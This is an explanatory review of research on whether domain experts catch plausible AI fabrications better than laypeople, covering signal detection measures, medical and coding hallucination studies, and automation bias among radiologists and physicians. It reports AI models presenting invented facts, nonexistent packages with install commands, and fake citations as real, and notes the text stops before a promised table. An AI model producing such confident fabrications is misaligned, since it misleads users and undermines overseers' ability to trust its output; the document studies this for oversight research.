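# How overseer expertise affects whether plausible AI fabrications are caught

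## What does it take to catch a plausible fabrication?

Generative AI systems sometimes state things that are false, write programs that don't work, and cite papers that don't exist. Such output usually reads as fluently as correct output, so the way it is written is little help in spotting it. Researchers mostly call it hallucination, although *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) points out that the field has no settled definition of the term. Here, fabrication means any AI output that looks like a fact, working code or a real source but is false, faulty or made up, whether or not there was any intent to deceive.

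The overseer who decides whether to accept an AI's output may be a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, a programmer reviewing a patch, or a weaker AI checking a stronger one. The question is how far that decision depends on domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the output's subject. Norman and colleagues define a hallucination as a statement that comes without qualifying language and that a human expert capable of the assessment judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. This definition makes expert judgment the standard for what a fabrication is, but leaves open whether people without the expertise can catch one by some other means.

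Catching plausible fabrications will also matter beyond today's tools, because AI systems increasingly do work that the people in charge of them cannot fully judge. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise such systems anyway. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described it as using limited amounts of human oversight effectively to align the training of AI models, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a dependency trap, in which people want AI to help where expert judgment is unreliable or scarce, but need human judgment to be confident that the AI remains reliable there. An AI agent can also act faster than a person can review its work, as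 *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Researchers test possible remedies in sandwiching experiments, where non-experts supervise a model with the help of some method and experts then score the result. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

### Statements, code and references

False statements, the most familiar kind of fabrication, are harder to catch when they are more plausible, even on everyday subjects. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, answer general-knowledge questions correctly and then write a slightly false and a grossly false version of each answer. Asked what colour the sun is when seen from space, the model correctly answered white. The slightly false version gave the sun a pale violet hue, and the grossly false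 one made it neon green and added a story about a secret closely guarded by space agencies. The 419 people who rated these answers online identified 52.94% of the gross fabrications but only 28.56% of the slight ones.

Some faulty code fails to compile or crashes, so the machine reports the error automatically. Overseers have more trouble with what *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) classes as a functional correctness hallucination, where the program compiles and runs without errors but does not meet its requirements. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) also distinguish ordinary bugs from code with no basis in reality by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what it rests on. The debugger could fix a wrong boundary in a sorting routine, because the algorithm is real, but not a program that imports a non-existent module.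 Both count as fabrications here if the AI offers them as working code.

Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible programming requests, some of which broke a theorem while others named a software package that does not exist. The models wrote ungrounded code in 54% of responses, and two thirds of those fabrications carried no caveat. In 43% of the fabrications, the code would compile and run, and the only error was a claim in the comments or explanation. One request concerned a made-up package for cleaning up user-submitted HTML. The model with the best overall record in the study described it as a lightweight library from Microsoft and supplied an install command. That invented detail removes the reader's reason to check whether the package exists, and an attacker who registers the name can deliver malicious code to anyone who runs the command.

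Invented references are the most clear-cut fabrications to study, because a cited work either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 invented ones entered four large collections in 2025 alone. Many papers contained a small proportion of them, scattered among real references, rather than a few worthless manuscripts containing most of them. This makes them about as hard as possible to catch by checking only a sample. Some are also partly real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a reference with the true title and venue of an existing paper, but entirely wrong authors and a page number on which no paper in that volume begins.

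### Three routes to a catch

An overseer can notice that a claim conflicts with something they already know. One of the impossible requests in the study by Dasu and colleagues asked for a module that guarantees agreement among computers on a fully asynchronous network even if one of them crashes. A specialist in distributed systems knows that a theorem rules this out for any deterministic procedure. Someone who doesn't know the theorem could read a page of neat code for the module and find nothing wrong. Recognizing the conflict requires domain expertise, more or less by definition, but the overseer doesn't need to suspect anything beforehand.

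A reader can also catch a fabrication by noticing a contradiction, as when an explanation doesn't match the code beneath it or two figures in a report are inconsistent. Careful reading can then sometimes substitute for knowledge of the subject. But technical language obscures contradictions as well as facts. Another of the impossible requests was for a program that always takes two locks in one consistent order while one thread takes A before B and another takes B before A. The conflict is obvious only to a reader who knows that a lock controls access to a shared resource and a thread is one of several strands of a program running at once. A good fabrication may also contain no contradiction. The statement that the sun looks pale violet from space is consistent with the rest of the answer.

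The remaining way to catch a fabrication is to look it up. Anyone can search a library catalogue for a title or a package registry for a name, so references and package names seem the most promising cases for an overseer without domain expertise. A specialist might recognise at once that the computing education paper was attributed to the wrong people, but someone outside the field could find this out from the proceedings. Even so, Zhao and colleagues reason that authors who know the literature less well need more effort to identify a non-existent work.

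In some subjects, an overseer has no single source to check an answer against. Norman and colleagues asked a political scientist and a physician for model answers to 64 questions about voting procedures and medical complaints. The law settles who may register to vote in Arizona, so an overseer can check that answer against an official source. In medicine, a doctor often has to narrow down several possible diagnoses through tests and treatment, and no one document gives the answer. When the researchers pressed the physician for his source, he said "med school". An automatic scoring system gave his answers a considerably worse hallucination score than those of GPT-3.5, which tended to name conditions, drugs and treatment protocols. The researchers rightly treat this as a failure of the scoring, but it also shows how an overseer who takes visible sourcing as a sign of truth could prefer GPT-3.5's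 answers to the physician's.

Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment seem to have used something like all these routes. When asked afterwards why they had judged answers to be fabrications, 70.64% mentioned unverifiable claims, 58% logical errors and 57.52% a lack of common sense. These are recollections, and people do not always report accurately how they reached a judgment. Still, the participants gave the right sort of reasons but missed most of the slight fabrications.

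According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, overseers succeed only if the relevant cues are available and they notice and interpret them correctly. Domain expertise mostly helps with noticing and interpreting. It can't help when there is no cue, and a well-formed install command for an unfamiliar package gives no sign that the package is fabricated until someone checks the registry. So look-up needs the least knowledge to carry out, but knowledge often determines whether overseers think to do it, where they search, and whether they can tell if what they found supports the claim.

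The mix of fabrications may be changing as models improve. Dasu and colleagues found that models with at most 7 billion parameters fabricated on 84% of theoretically impossible requests, while models with at least 80 billion did so on 32%. For plausible packages and features that do not exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. If that pattern holds more widely, the remaining fabrications will tend to be ones that an overseer cannot catch through general understanding and must check against some record of what exists.

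### Catch rates and false alarms

Comparing overseers by the percentage of claims they judge correctly mixes up how well each person can tell fabrications from sound claims with how readily each person objects. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists developed for judgments on uncertain evidence, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it for this purpose in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

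Two rates describe an overseer's performance. The catch rate, H, is the share of fabrications that the overseer flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct items that the overseer wrongly flags. Suppose that every claim arouses some degree of suspicion and that the overseer flags it when the suspicion passes a threshold. Fabrications arouse more suspicion on average, but there is variation on both sides, so the two sets of claims form overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations:

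d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of zero means that the overseer cannot tell fabrications from sound claims at all. The threshold has a measure of its own, the response criterion c, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give as

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

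A positive c means a general readiness to accept, a negative c a general readiness to reject. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses two imaginary people trying to recognise faces they have seen before to show how far percentages can mislead. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% and wrongly claims to know 50%. Averaged over old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d' of 2, which on the theory's assumptions means their memories are equally good. The percentages differ because the second person is more willing to say yes.

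For an overseer, the difference is clearest when fabrications are rare. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims, 50 are fabricated. An expert catches 80% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine claims. A novice catches 40% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 20% of the genuine claims. A third overseer accepts every claim without reading it.

| | Expert | Novice | Accepts everything |
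|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications caught, of 50 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| False alarms, of 950 | 95 | 190 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts, of 1,000 | 895 | 780 | 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 10% | no flags |
| Fabrications among accepted claims | 10 of 865 | 30 of 790 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Sensitivity d' | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0 (by convention) |
| Criterion c | 0.2 | 0.5 | undefined |

An overseer who flags nothing gets more verdicts right than the expert. This alone should rule out accuracy as a measure when most of the output is sound.

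The table also shows how much a flag raises the chance that a claim is a fabrication. That chance is 5% before anyone reads the claim, about 30% if the expert flags it, and just under 10% if the novice does. Finding one fabrication therefore takes a little over three look-ups when checking the expert's flags, more than ten when checking the novice's, and twenty when checking claims at random. The novice's flags are more useful than random checking, though perhaps not useful enough for an organisation to act on. The novice is also more inclined than the expert to accept claims, yet raises twice as many false alarms, because sound and fabricated claims seem almost equally suspicious to someone who does not know the subject.

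Catch rate alone is no safer a measure than accuracy. Suppose the expert objects less readily, perhaps because each objection delays a project, and the false alarm rate falls to 0.01. With d' unchanged, the catch rate drops to about 0.42. A study that recorded only catches would then show the expert and the novice performing about the same, although roughly two in three of the expert's flags would now be right. For this reason, Wixted insists that a test must include items of both kinds, and remarks that researchers still surprisingly often present only one.

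A flag is more likely to be right when fabrications are common, and experiments usually make them far more common than they are in ordinary use. Nahar and colleagues, for example, showed each participant twelve fabrications and six genuine answers. If half of the 1,000 claims above were fabrications, 89% of the expert's flags and 67% of the novice's would be right, even though neither had become better at detecting them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that invented works made up only 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv in August 2025. An expert who judged those references by eye, with the same H and F, would be right in about 3% of flags. When fabrications are that rare, only a check with a very low false alarm rate is of much practical use, which favours looking references up over judging them by impression.

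Separating sensitivity from the criterion also helps in choosing a remedy. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because their criterion changes, so measures to sharpen their perception would fail. Different criteria also partly explained why radiologists read the same X-ray differently. The profession responded by reading all images first with a low threshold for suspicion, then re-reading the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

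Warning people that answers might contain inaccurate information seems to improve their ability to spot fabrications more than it increases their general distrust. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, such a warning raised the catch rate for slight fabrications from 25.28% to 31.76% and for gross ones from 48.39% to 57.39%, while the average rating of genuine answers barely changed. However, an average rating on a five-point scale doesn't directly measure how often people mistook genuine answers for fabrications.

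The measure d' is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot check this from yes-or-no answers. With graded answers, researchers can check it and also compute sensitivity over the whole range of criteria. The formula for d' also fails when someone catches everything or never raises a false alarm. This happens easily in small studies, and researchers then have to apply a correction.

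### What counts as expertise

In the example, the expert had a higher d' by assumption. Evidence on whether real experts do is only as good as the method used to decide who is an expert. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who have the background to judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish people who evaluate outputs from developers who monitor a system's technical performance. The two kinds of knowledge probably help in different ways. Someone who knows that language models invent package names has a reason to check the registry, even without knowing anything about the package, but may have no idea whether a proposed drug dose is dangerous.

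In the study by Nahar and colleagues, 59% of participants were college students or held at least a bachelor's degree, 57.52% rated their own computer expertise as high, and 31.26% used chatbots several times a week or more. As a group they still missed over two thirds of the slight fabrications, so neither their general education nor their experience with computers and chatbots was enough to make the group reliable. The reported results do not show whether the better educated or more experienced participants did better than the rest.

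Overseers must also be willing to check. Norman and colleagues say users fail to notice a wrong answer either because they lack the expertise to assess it or because they do not put in the effort. Nahar and colleagues observe that stronger motivation cannot improve detection without sufficient ability or prior knowledge, and an expert who accepts the output without checking it catches nothing either. Even an expert who is trying can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against one's own knowledge or the evidence. A study that compares busy specialists with well-paid novices may therefore find a small difference for reasons unrelated to what either group knows.

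Researchers rarely measure domain knowledge directly. They infer it from a job title, a degree or years of practice, or they ask people to rate themselves. Norman and colleagues relied on a doctorate and a medical board certification, which do not establish that the holder knows the answer to a particular question. Zhao and colleagues used the number of papers that a manuscript's last author had published by 2022. On arXiv, that number was 62.1% lower for authors who cited invented works than for a matched comparison group. Less familiarity with the literature may explain part of the gap, but so may carelessness or heavier use of AI by younger researchers, and a count of papers cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could measure knowledge more directly by asking each overseer the underlying questions before showing them any AI output, then comparing H and F between the items the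 overseer knew and those they did not.

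## Do experts catch more false statements than laypeople?

On health questions, experts catch clearly more false statements than laypeople, but they still miss many. *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, giving the same answers to people with a medical degree, people with no medical background and several language models. Most other studies test a single group, so they show what people with a given level of knowledge can catch, but not how much that knowledge helped.

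### The same health answers, judged by both groups

The questions in MedHalu come from three collections. HealthQA has questions that medical experts wrote to go with articles on a health website, LiveQA has real enquiries to the US National Library of Medicine, and MedicationQA has mainly consumers' questions about drugs. The researchers had GPT-3.5 deliberately write answers that contradicted established facts, contradicted themselves or did not address the question. About a quarter of MedHalu's answers had no planted error.

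Thirty experts and thirty laypeople, all native English speakers in the UK hired online, judged a sample of 500 answers. Each person had two hours to judge 50 answers, and three people from each group judged every answer. The main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of fabricated answers caught with the share of flags that are right, does the same for correct answers, and averages the two results.

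| | HealthQA | LiveQA | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Macro-F1, laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1, GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| H − F, experts | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| H − F, laypeople | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| H − F, GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The lower half of the table gives the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, calculated from Agarwal and colleagues' published recall figures. A perfect judge would score 1, and someone guessing would score 0 no matter how often they objected. Experts scored highest on all three collections, but on LiveQA they did little better than guessing. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, did about as well as the laypeople.

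If the sample had the same mix of correct and fabricated answers as the whole collection, the HealthQA scores imply that experts caught about 78% of the fabrications and laypeople about 59%, while each group wrongly flagged roughly one in ten correct answers. The experts' advantage therefore did not come just from objecting more often.

The study breaks down scores by type of error only for the models, so it is less clear which errors experts catch more often than laypeople. On HealthQA, GPT-4 did best on answers that contradicted themselves (0.72), then on factual errors (0.65), and worst on answers that missed the question (0.61). The researchers explain that a self-contradiction is visible in the answer itself, while recognising a factual error takes medical knowledge. One self-contradictory answer blamed fresh fruit for most allergies and then recommended a diet of fresh fruit to avoid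 them. One factual error attributed pneumonia mainly to long exposure to cold, and also to too much dairy. This resembles common folk belief, so a layperson could easily accept it. If people are like the models in this respect, the experts' advantage should be largest on factual errors.

LiveQA questions average about 42 words, against seven or eight in the other two collections, and many describe a personal situation. For example, an airport worker asked when they could return to work without exposing people to shingles. A question like that may have several defensible answers, which makes it harder to say that a given answer is wrong.

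The experts' advantage came partly from looking things up. When asked how they had reached their verdicts, they mentioned prior knowledge and references such as UpToDate and the website of Britain's National Health Service. The gap therefore reflects both what experts remember and how well they know where to look. Some of that knowledge can also be passed on in writing. When the researchers added the experts' reasons to GPT-4's instructions, its score on HealthQA rose from 0.57 to 0.64.

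The comparison has several weaknesses. An undergraduate degree in health or medicine was enough to count as an expert, and nearly half of the experts had nothing higher. Some answers that the study counts as fabricated are not false. For example, "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you" is only an unhelpful reply to a question about ear drops and a broken eardrum. The researchers also report almost perfect agreement between the experts and the intended labels, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.83. That is hard to reconcile with the same experts judging only 59% to 81% of answers correctly. The direction of the result is believable, but its exact size is less certain.

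Within medicine, more expertise does not always make a clear difference. In *Feasibility of a Specialized Large Language Model for Postgraduate Medical Examination Preparation*, examination candidates and examiners reviewed answers from a study tool built on GPT-4. The examiners labelled 22.9% of the answers they saw as hallucinations and the candidates 14.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Examiners were much more likely to flag what the study calls deviations (67.5% against 31.3%). Without an independent count of the real errors, we can't tell from these flagging rates whether the examiners caught more mistakes or were simply stricter.

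Other evidence suggests that people without medical knowledge trust wrong medical answers about as much as right ones. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) rated the trustworthiness of low-accuracy AI answers at 4.06 on average and doctors' answers at 3.85, a difference that was not significant.

Outside medicine, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people whether news items were legitimate and whether a person or a machine had written them. People who rated their own domain expertise higher were more accurate, but the correlation was 0.35, so self-rated expertise accounted for only about 12% of the variation between people. Accuracy also declined after about 30 judgments in a row, so fatigue may have lowered everyone's scores in MedHalu, where each person judged 50 answers.

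### Learners and engineering students

People often ask chatbots about subjects they don't yet know, which makes it hard for them to notice mistakes. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and gave factually wrong answers at preselected points. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, had an online textbook, search engines, a button under every reply for reporting problems, and a small bonus for using it. Even so, learners had on average only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to the university's own account, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025).

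The learners' practice work suggests that most believed the chatbot's errors, though some may have noticed an error without reporting it. Participants who saw errors solved 25% to 30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% for a control group that saw none.

When the chatbot was wrong, practice scores dropped more for learners who knew less about statistics, and for women. Learners with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often, while people with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers reported fewer. These results do not establish that knowing more statistics made learners more likely to report an error. Statistical knowledge may have limited the damage in another way, for instance by letting learners solve a problem without relying on the bad explanation.

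The learners' own accounts help explain the low rate. Some assumed the chatbot knew better than they did and accepted its answers without checking. Others checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This is efficient for specialists, because a conflict with solid knowledge is good evidence of an error. But beginners have few beliefs that a false statement could conflict with, and some of those beliefs are wrong.

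A follow-up by the same team, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), tested two changes to the chatbot. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to consult other resources more. This fits the distinction between the ways of catching an error, since a shorter text makes flawed reasoning easier to see but doesn't supply a missing fact. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

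Students who had already encountered the material did far better in a study by Deutsch and Oca (2026), *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*. The 38 participants had all taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each judged four GPT-5.1 solutions to multiple-choice questions on basic concepts. Two of the solutions were wrong. GPT-5.1 had not been asked to make these mistakes, and it made them in most of 100 repeated attempts.

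The students rejected wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgments, a catch rate of 92.1%, and correct solutions in 16 of 76, a false alarm rate of 21.1%. In signal detection terms, d' was about 2.2 and the criterion about −0.3, so the students distinguished wrong solutions from correct ones well and leaned slightly towards rejection. The paper concludes that engineering students do not reliably detect hallucinated solutions, which is a harsh reading of these figures.

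Confidence did not reliably indicate who was right. Participants were highly confident in most of their judgments, whether correct or not, including several of the six in which they accepted a wrong solution. Students who felt more confident in their ability to detect hallucinations tended to score lower overall (correlation −0.301), though at this sample size that could be chance (p = .066). Students who used AI more often also tended to score lower (correlation −0.364, p = .025).

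Deutsch and Oca describe both results as lower accuracy in detecting hallucinations, but the score counted all four judgments, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent users may therefore have been too suspicious of correct answers rather than too trusting of wrong ones. The finding is also the opposite of Li and colleagues', whose experienced chatbot users reported more errors. Deutsch and Oca's study used four questions and 38 volunteers from one university, so it can't settle the question.

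The gap between 15% and 92% is too wide to attribute to knowledge alone. The engineering students were told to judge each solution, and half of the solutions were wrong, whereas the statistics learners had to become suspicious on their own while trying to learn. A fair test of expertise would give beginners and advanced students the same task, which neither study did.

### Knowing the particular fact

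In *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026), three annotators did little better than guessing at telling true answers from fabricated ones, despite their biomedical training. They earned 50 dollars an hour and had no time limit. For each of 120 questions, they saw a passage of evidence and two nearly identical answers, one true and one fabricated, with the differing words highlighted. Their majority verdicts had a macro-F1 of 53.3 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50. Their individual scores ranged from 54.2 to 57.5.

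GPT-4o made the fabrications by altering correct answers based on published medical abstracts, usually by a single word or number. One true answer reported increased mortality in patients with head injuries, and the false version changed "with" to "without". Another false version replaced one inflammation-related protein with a different one, and a third lowered a threshold on a scan from 60 to 50 units. Kwok and colleagues selected for deceptive fabrications by keeping only those that a language model wrongly preferred to the true answer.

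A doctor who had not read a particular study could not tell from general medical knowledge whether it set its threshold at 50 or 60, because either number would look reasonable. The researchers attribute the low scores to the passages shown, which they say often lacked the sentence that would have refuted the false answer. GPT-4o's results fit that explanation. The model scored 60.2 with no evidence, 91.3 with the right passage and 47.2 with a wrong one.

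However, the explanation is incomplete. The benchmark's automatic search found the right passage for more than 90% of questions, and GPT-4o scored 89.5 using the retrieved passages. Annotators who saw the same text should have been able to do much better than chance, so either their passages were shorter or they overlooked refutations in the text. When the researchers dropped the pairs that a later check against the full source had not confirmed as contradictions, the majority score rose only to 58.5.

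The annotators also agreed with one another far more often than they would have if they had guessed independently (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42). Since they were right only slightly more than half the time, they must often have chosen the same wrong answer. Simple ignorance would have scattered their choices, so something in the fabrications apparently made them more convincing to trained readers, as it had to the language model.

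MedFabric had no lay group, so it cannot show that expertise doesn't help with such items. Practising doctors might also do better than the paper's annotators. MedFabric describes the annotators as expert clinicians in its abstract, but suggests in its limitations section that licensed clinicians would make a better panel.

*AI in the Classroom* gives a small example of the same dependence on particular facts. ChatGPT told preclinical students at a British medical school that the drug protamine binds reversibly, which is plausible but wrong. According to the paper, they noticed only because a lecture had covered the correct mechanism. The students mostly used ChatGPT when they were stuck, which is when they were least likely to know the fact that would expose an error.

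A simple model makes the point more precise. Suppose an overseer holds the deciding fact for a share k of the items and always judges those correctly. On the rest, the overseer flags a proportion g, regardless of whether the item is sound. Then

H = k + (1 − k)g

F = (1 − k)g

and therefore H − F = k. In other words, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate estimates how often the overseer had the deciding fact, whether from memory, from looking it up or from spotting a contradiction. The model is cruder than the one with overlapping bell curves, because it leaves no room for a vague sense that something is off.

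By this measure, medical experts had the knowledge they needed for about two thirds of the HealthQA answers, and laypeople for half. For LiveQA, the shares fall to about 16% and 8%. The engineering students' share is 71%. The MedFabric annotators had to choose between two answers, so someone without the deciding fact would be right half the time by guessing. Their average score implies that they knew that fact in only about one case in nine. How much usable knowledge people with a relevant degree have therefore varies widely with how specialised the claim is.

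This also explains why experts are best at catching false statements in their own field. Computer engineering students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) most often reported catching hallucinations in coding and technical topics, although they probably also asked about those topics most. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking a test with an AI assistant, experts were more likely than others to recognise and ignore a hallucination. They mainly used the assistant to check answers they already had, whereas novices used it to get answers and so had nothing to compare its output with.

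### The size of the error

Whether readers catch a false statement also depends on how far it departs from the truth. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, untrained readers caught gross fabrications far more often than slight ones. They rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), giving genuine answers an average of 3.99, slight fabrications 3.21 and gross ones 2.43. On average, they could tell the three apart but still rated slight fabrications as more accurate than inaccurate.

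The same readers correctly recognised 72.28% of the genuine answers, so their low catch rates came partly from a general readiness to believe. That readiness is sensible when most statements are true, but it lets many fabrications through when two thirds of the statements are fabricated, as in this experiment. The paper describes the catch rates as at or below chance, but that comparison needs care because the rating scale had a middle option, and people who chose it neither accepted nor rejected the answer.

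The warning that raised catch rates in this experiment had a small effect, lowering the average rating of slight fabrications from 3.29 to 3.13 and of gross ones from 2.56 to 2.30. It did not stop people from liking or sharing them. A later experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), also found that warnings make people more alert. After a classification task with an AI assistant, 93% of people who had received information about AI error said they had noticed mistakes, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. However, these self-reports are weaker evidence than flagging the right mistakes would be.

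Non-specialists can do considerably better when the errors call for careful reading. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (2026), 639 participants caught 53.9% of 12 planted errors, which were invented citations, logical fallacies and conclusions that did not match the evidence. Readers can find signs of the last two kinds in the text itself.

How much expertise seems to matter depends largely on the kind of error researchers plant. The pneumonia answer in MedHalu contradicts something any doctor knows, which favours experts, but the altered thresholds in MedFabric fall outside what most doctors know, which removes that advantage. Errors that models make unprompted could resemble either kind, and only the engineering study used such errors under controlled conditions. The other fabrications came from models that are now old, and newer models may make fewer of the blunders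 that gave experts their clearest lead.

Experts, too, catch large errors more often than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They detected 29% of ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. The ratings were judgments rather than factual claims, but how the experts responded is relevant to any overseer. They revised their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI's rating was wrong and in 17% of cases where it was right, so experts who noticed a problem often left their own scores unchanged.

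## Why do experts miss errors once an AI has given its answer?

Experts sometimes accept a wrong answer from an AI in a case they would have judged correctly alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts that researchers first described this automation bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine. This bias leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, when someone overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it.

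*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) defines deference as giving an AI's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment. Deference is not a bias in itself, because whether it is appropriate depends on the quality of the recommendation and the grounds for accepting it.

Automation bias also complicates the simple model of expertise, in which an overseer who holds the deciding fact always uses it. Suppose instead that the overseer gives way to the AI in a share b of the cases where its wrong answer contradicts what they know. With k, as before, for the share of items on which the overseer holds the deciding fact, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate becomes

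H − F = k(1 − b)

A score of 0.4 could then come from someone who knows the answer 40% of the time and never defers to the AI, or from someone who knows it 80% of the time and defers in half of those cases. A more knowledgeable overseer would help in the first case, but the second requires changing how people receive the AI's advice. Researchers need to know what the same people decide without the AI to tell the two cases apart.

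*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measures how often pathology experts abandoned an initially correct judgment after seeing wrong AI advice. This happened in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. Other experiments have found much larger effects, though few measure these reversals so directly.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment predates the use of language models in radiology. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

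When the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category only 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. When it was right, all three groups were correct about 80% of the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

Experience therefore helped considerably, but only when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital with a mostly accurate AI could easily miss the difference between the groups. If one suggestion in a hundred were wrong and everything else stayed the same, the inexperienced group would be right 79.1% of the time and the very experienced group 81.9%.

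The radiologists scored 80% with a correct suggestion in front of them, so that figure doesn't show how they would have done alone. If they would have graded only 60% of the images correctly without help, part of the gap between right and wrong suggestions comes from good advice helping them rather than bad advice hurting them. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) included an unaided baseline in their study of 223 health professionals, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and found that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

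In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared how the same readers judged mammograms with and without a commercial AI system. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and again with the AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, as they overlooked cancers that many of them had found before.

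The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 cases where the system had wrongly marked something as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 21% when working alone and 39% with the AI. Perhaps experienced readers can examine and dismiss a marked spot, but have nothing specific to check when a mark is missing. But the readers may also have become less willing to call any case suspicious in the second round, which would lower both their catch rate and their false alarm rate without any change in their ability to recognise cancer.

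### Wrong advice from language models

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial that tested whether training in the use of AI protects doctors from its errors. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the original recommendations. The other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

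Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The share of correct leading diagnoses was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Both groups received sound advice in three of the cases, so if the flawed advice did harm only in the cases where it appeared, it lowered reasoning scores in those cases by about 28 points. The loss was presumably larger still among physicians who looked at the advice, since only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

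The trial shows that bad AI advice could still mislead these physicians after the course. As Sánchez points out, it can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI, so it can compare the effect of bad advice only with that of good advice, not with that of no advice.

Training in the subject itself made a large difference in a simulation with radiology residents, who are qualified doctors training in the specialty. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared ten residents in their first three years with ten in their fourth or fifth. All had completed a rotation in breast imaging. They judged the same 15 fictional cases, written by GPT-4 Turbo and checked by two radiologists. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk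 and a short interpretation. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one.

The table compares these results with those of Dratsch and colleagues. The residents' figures show how often they recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

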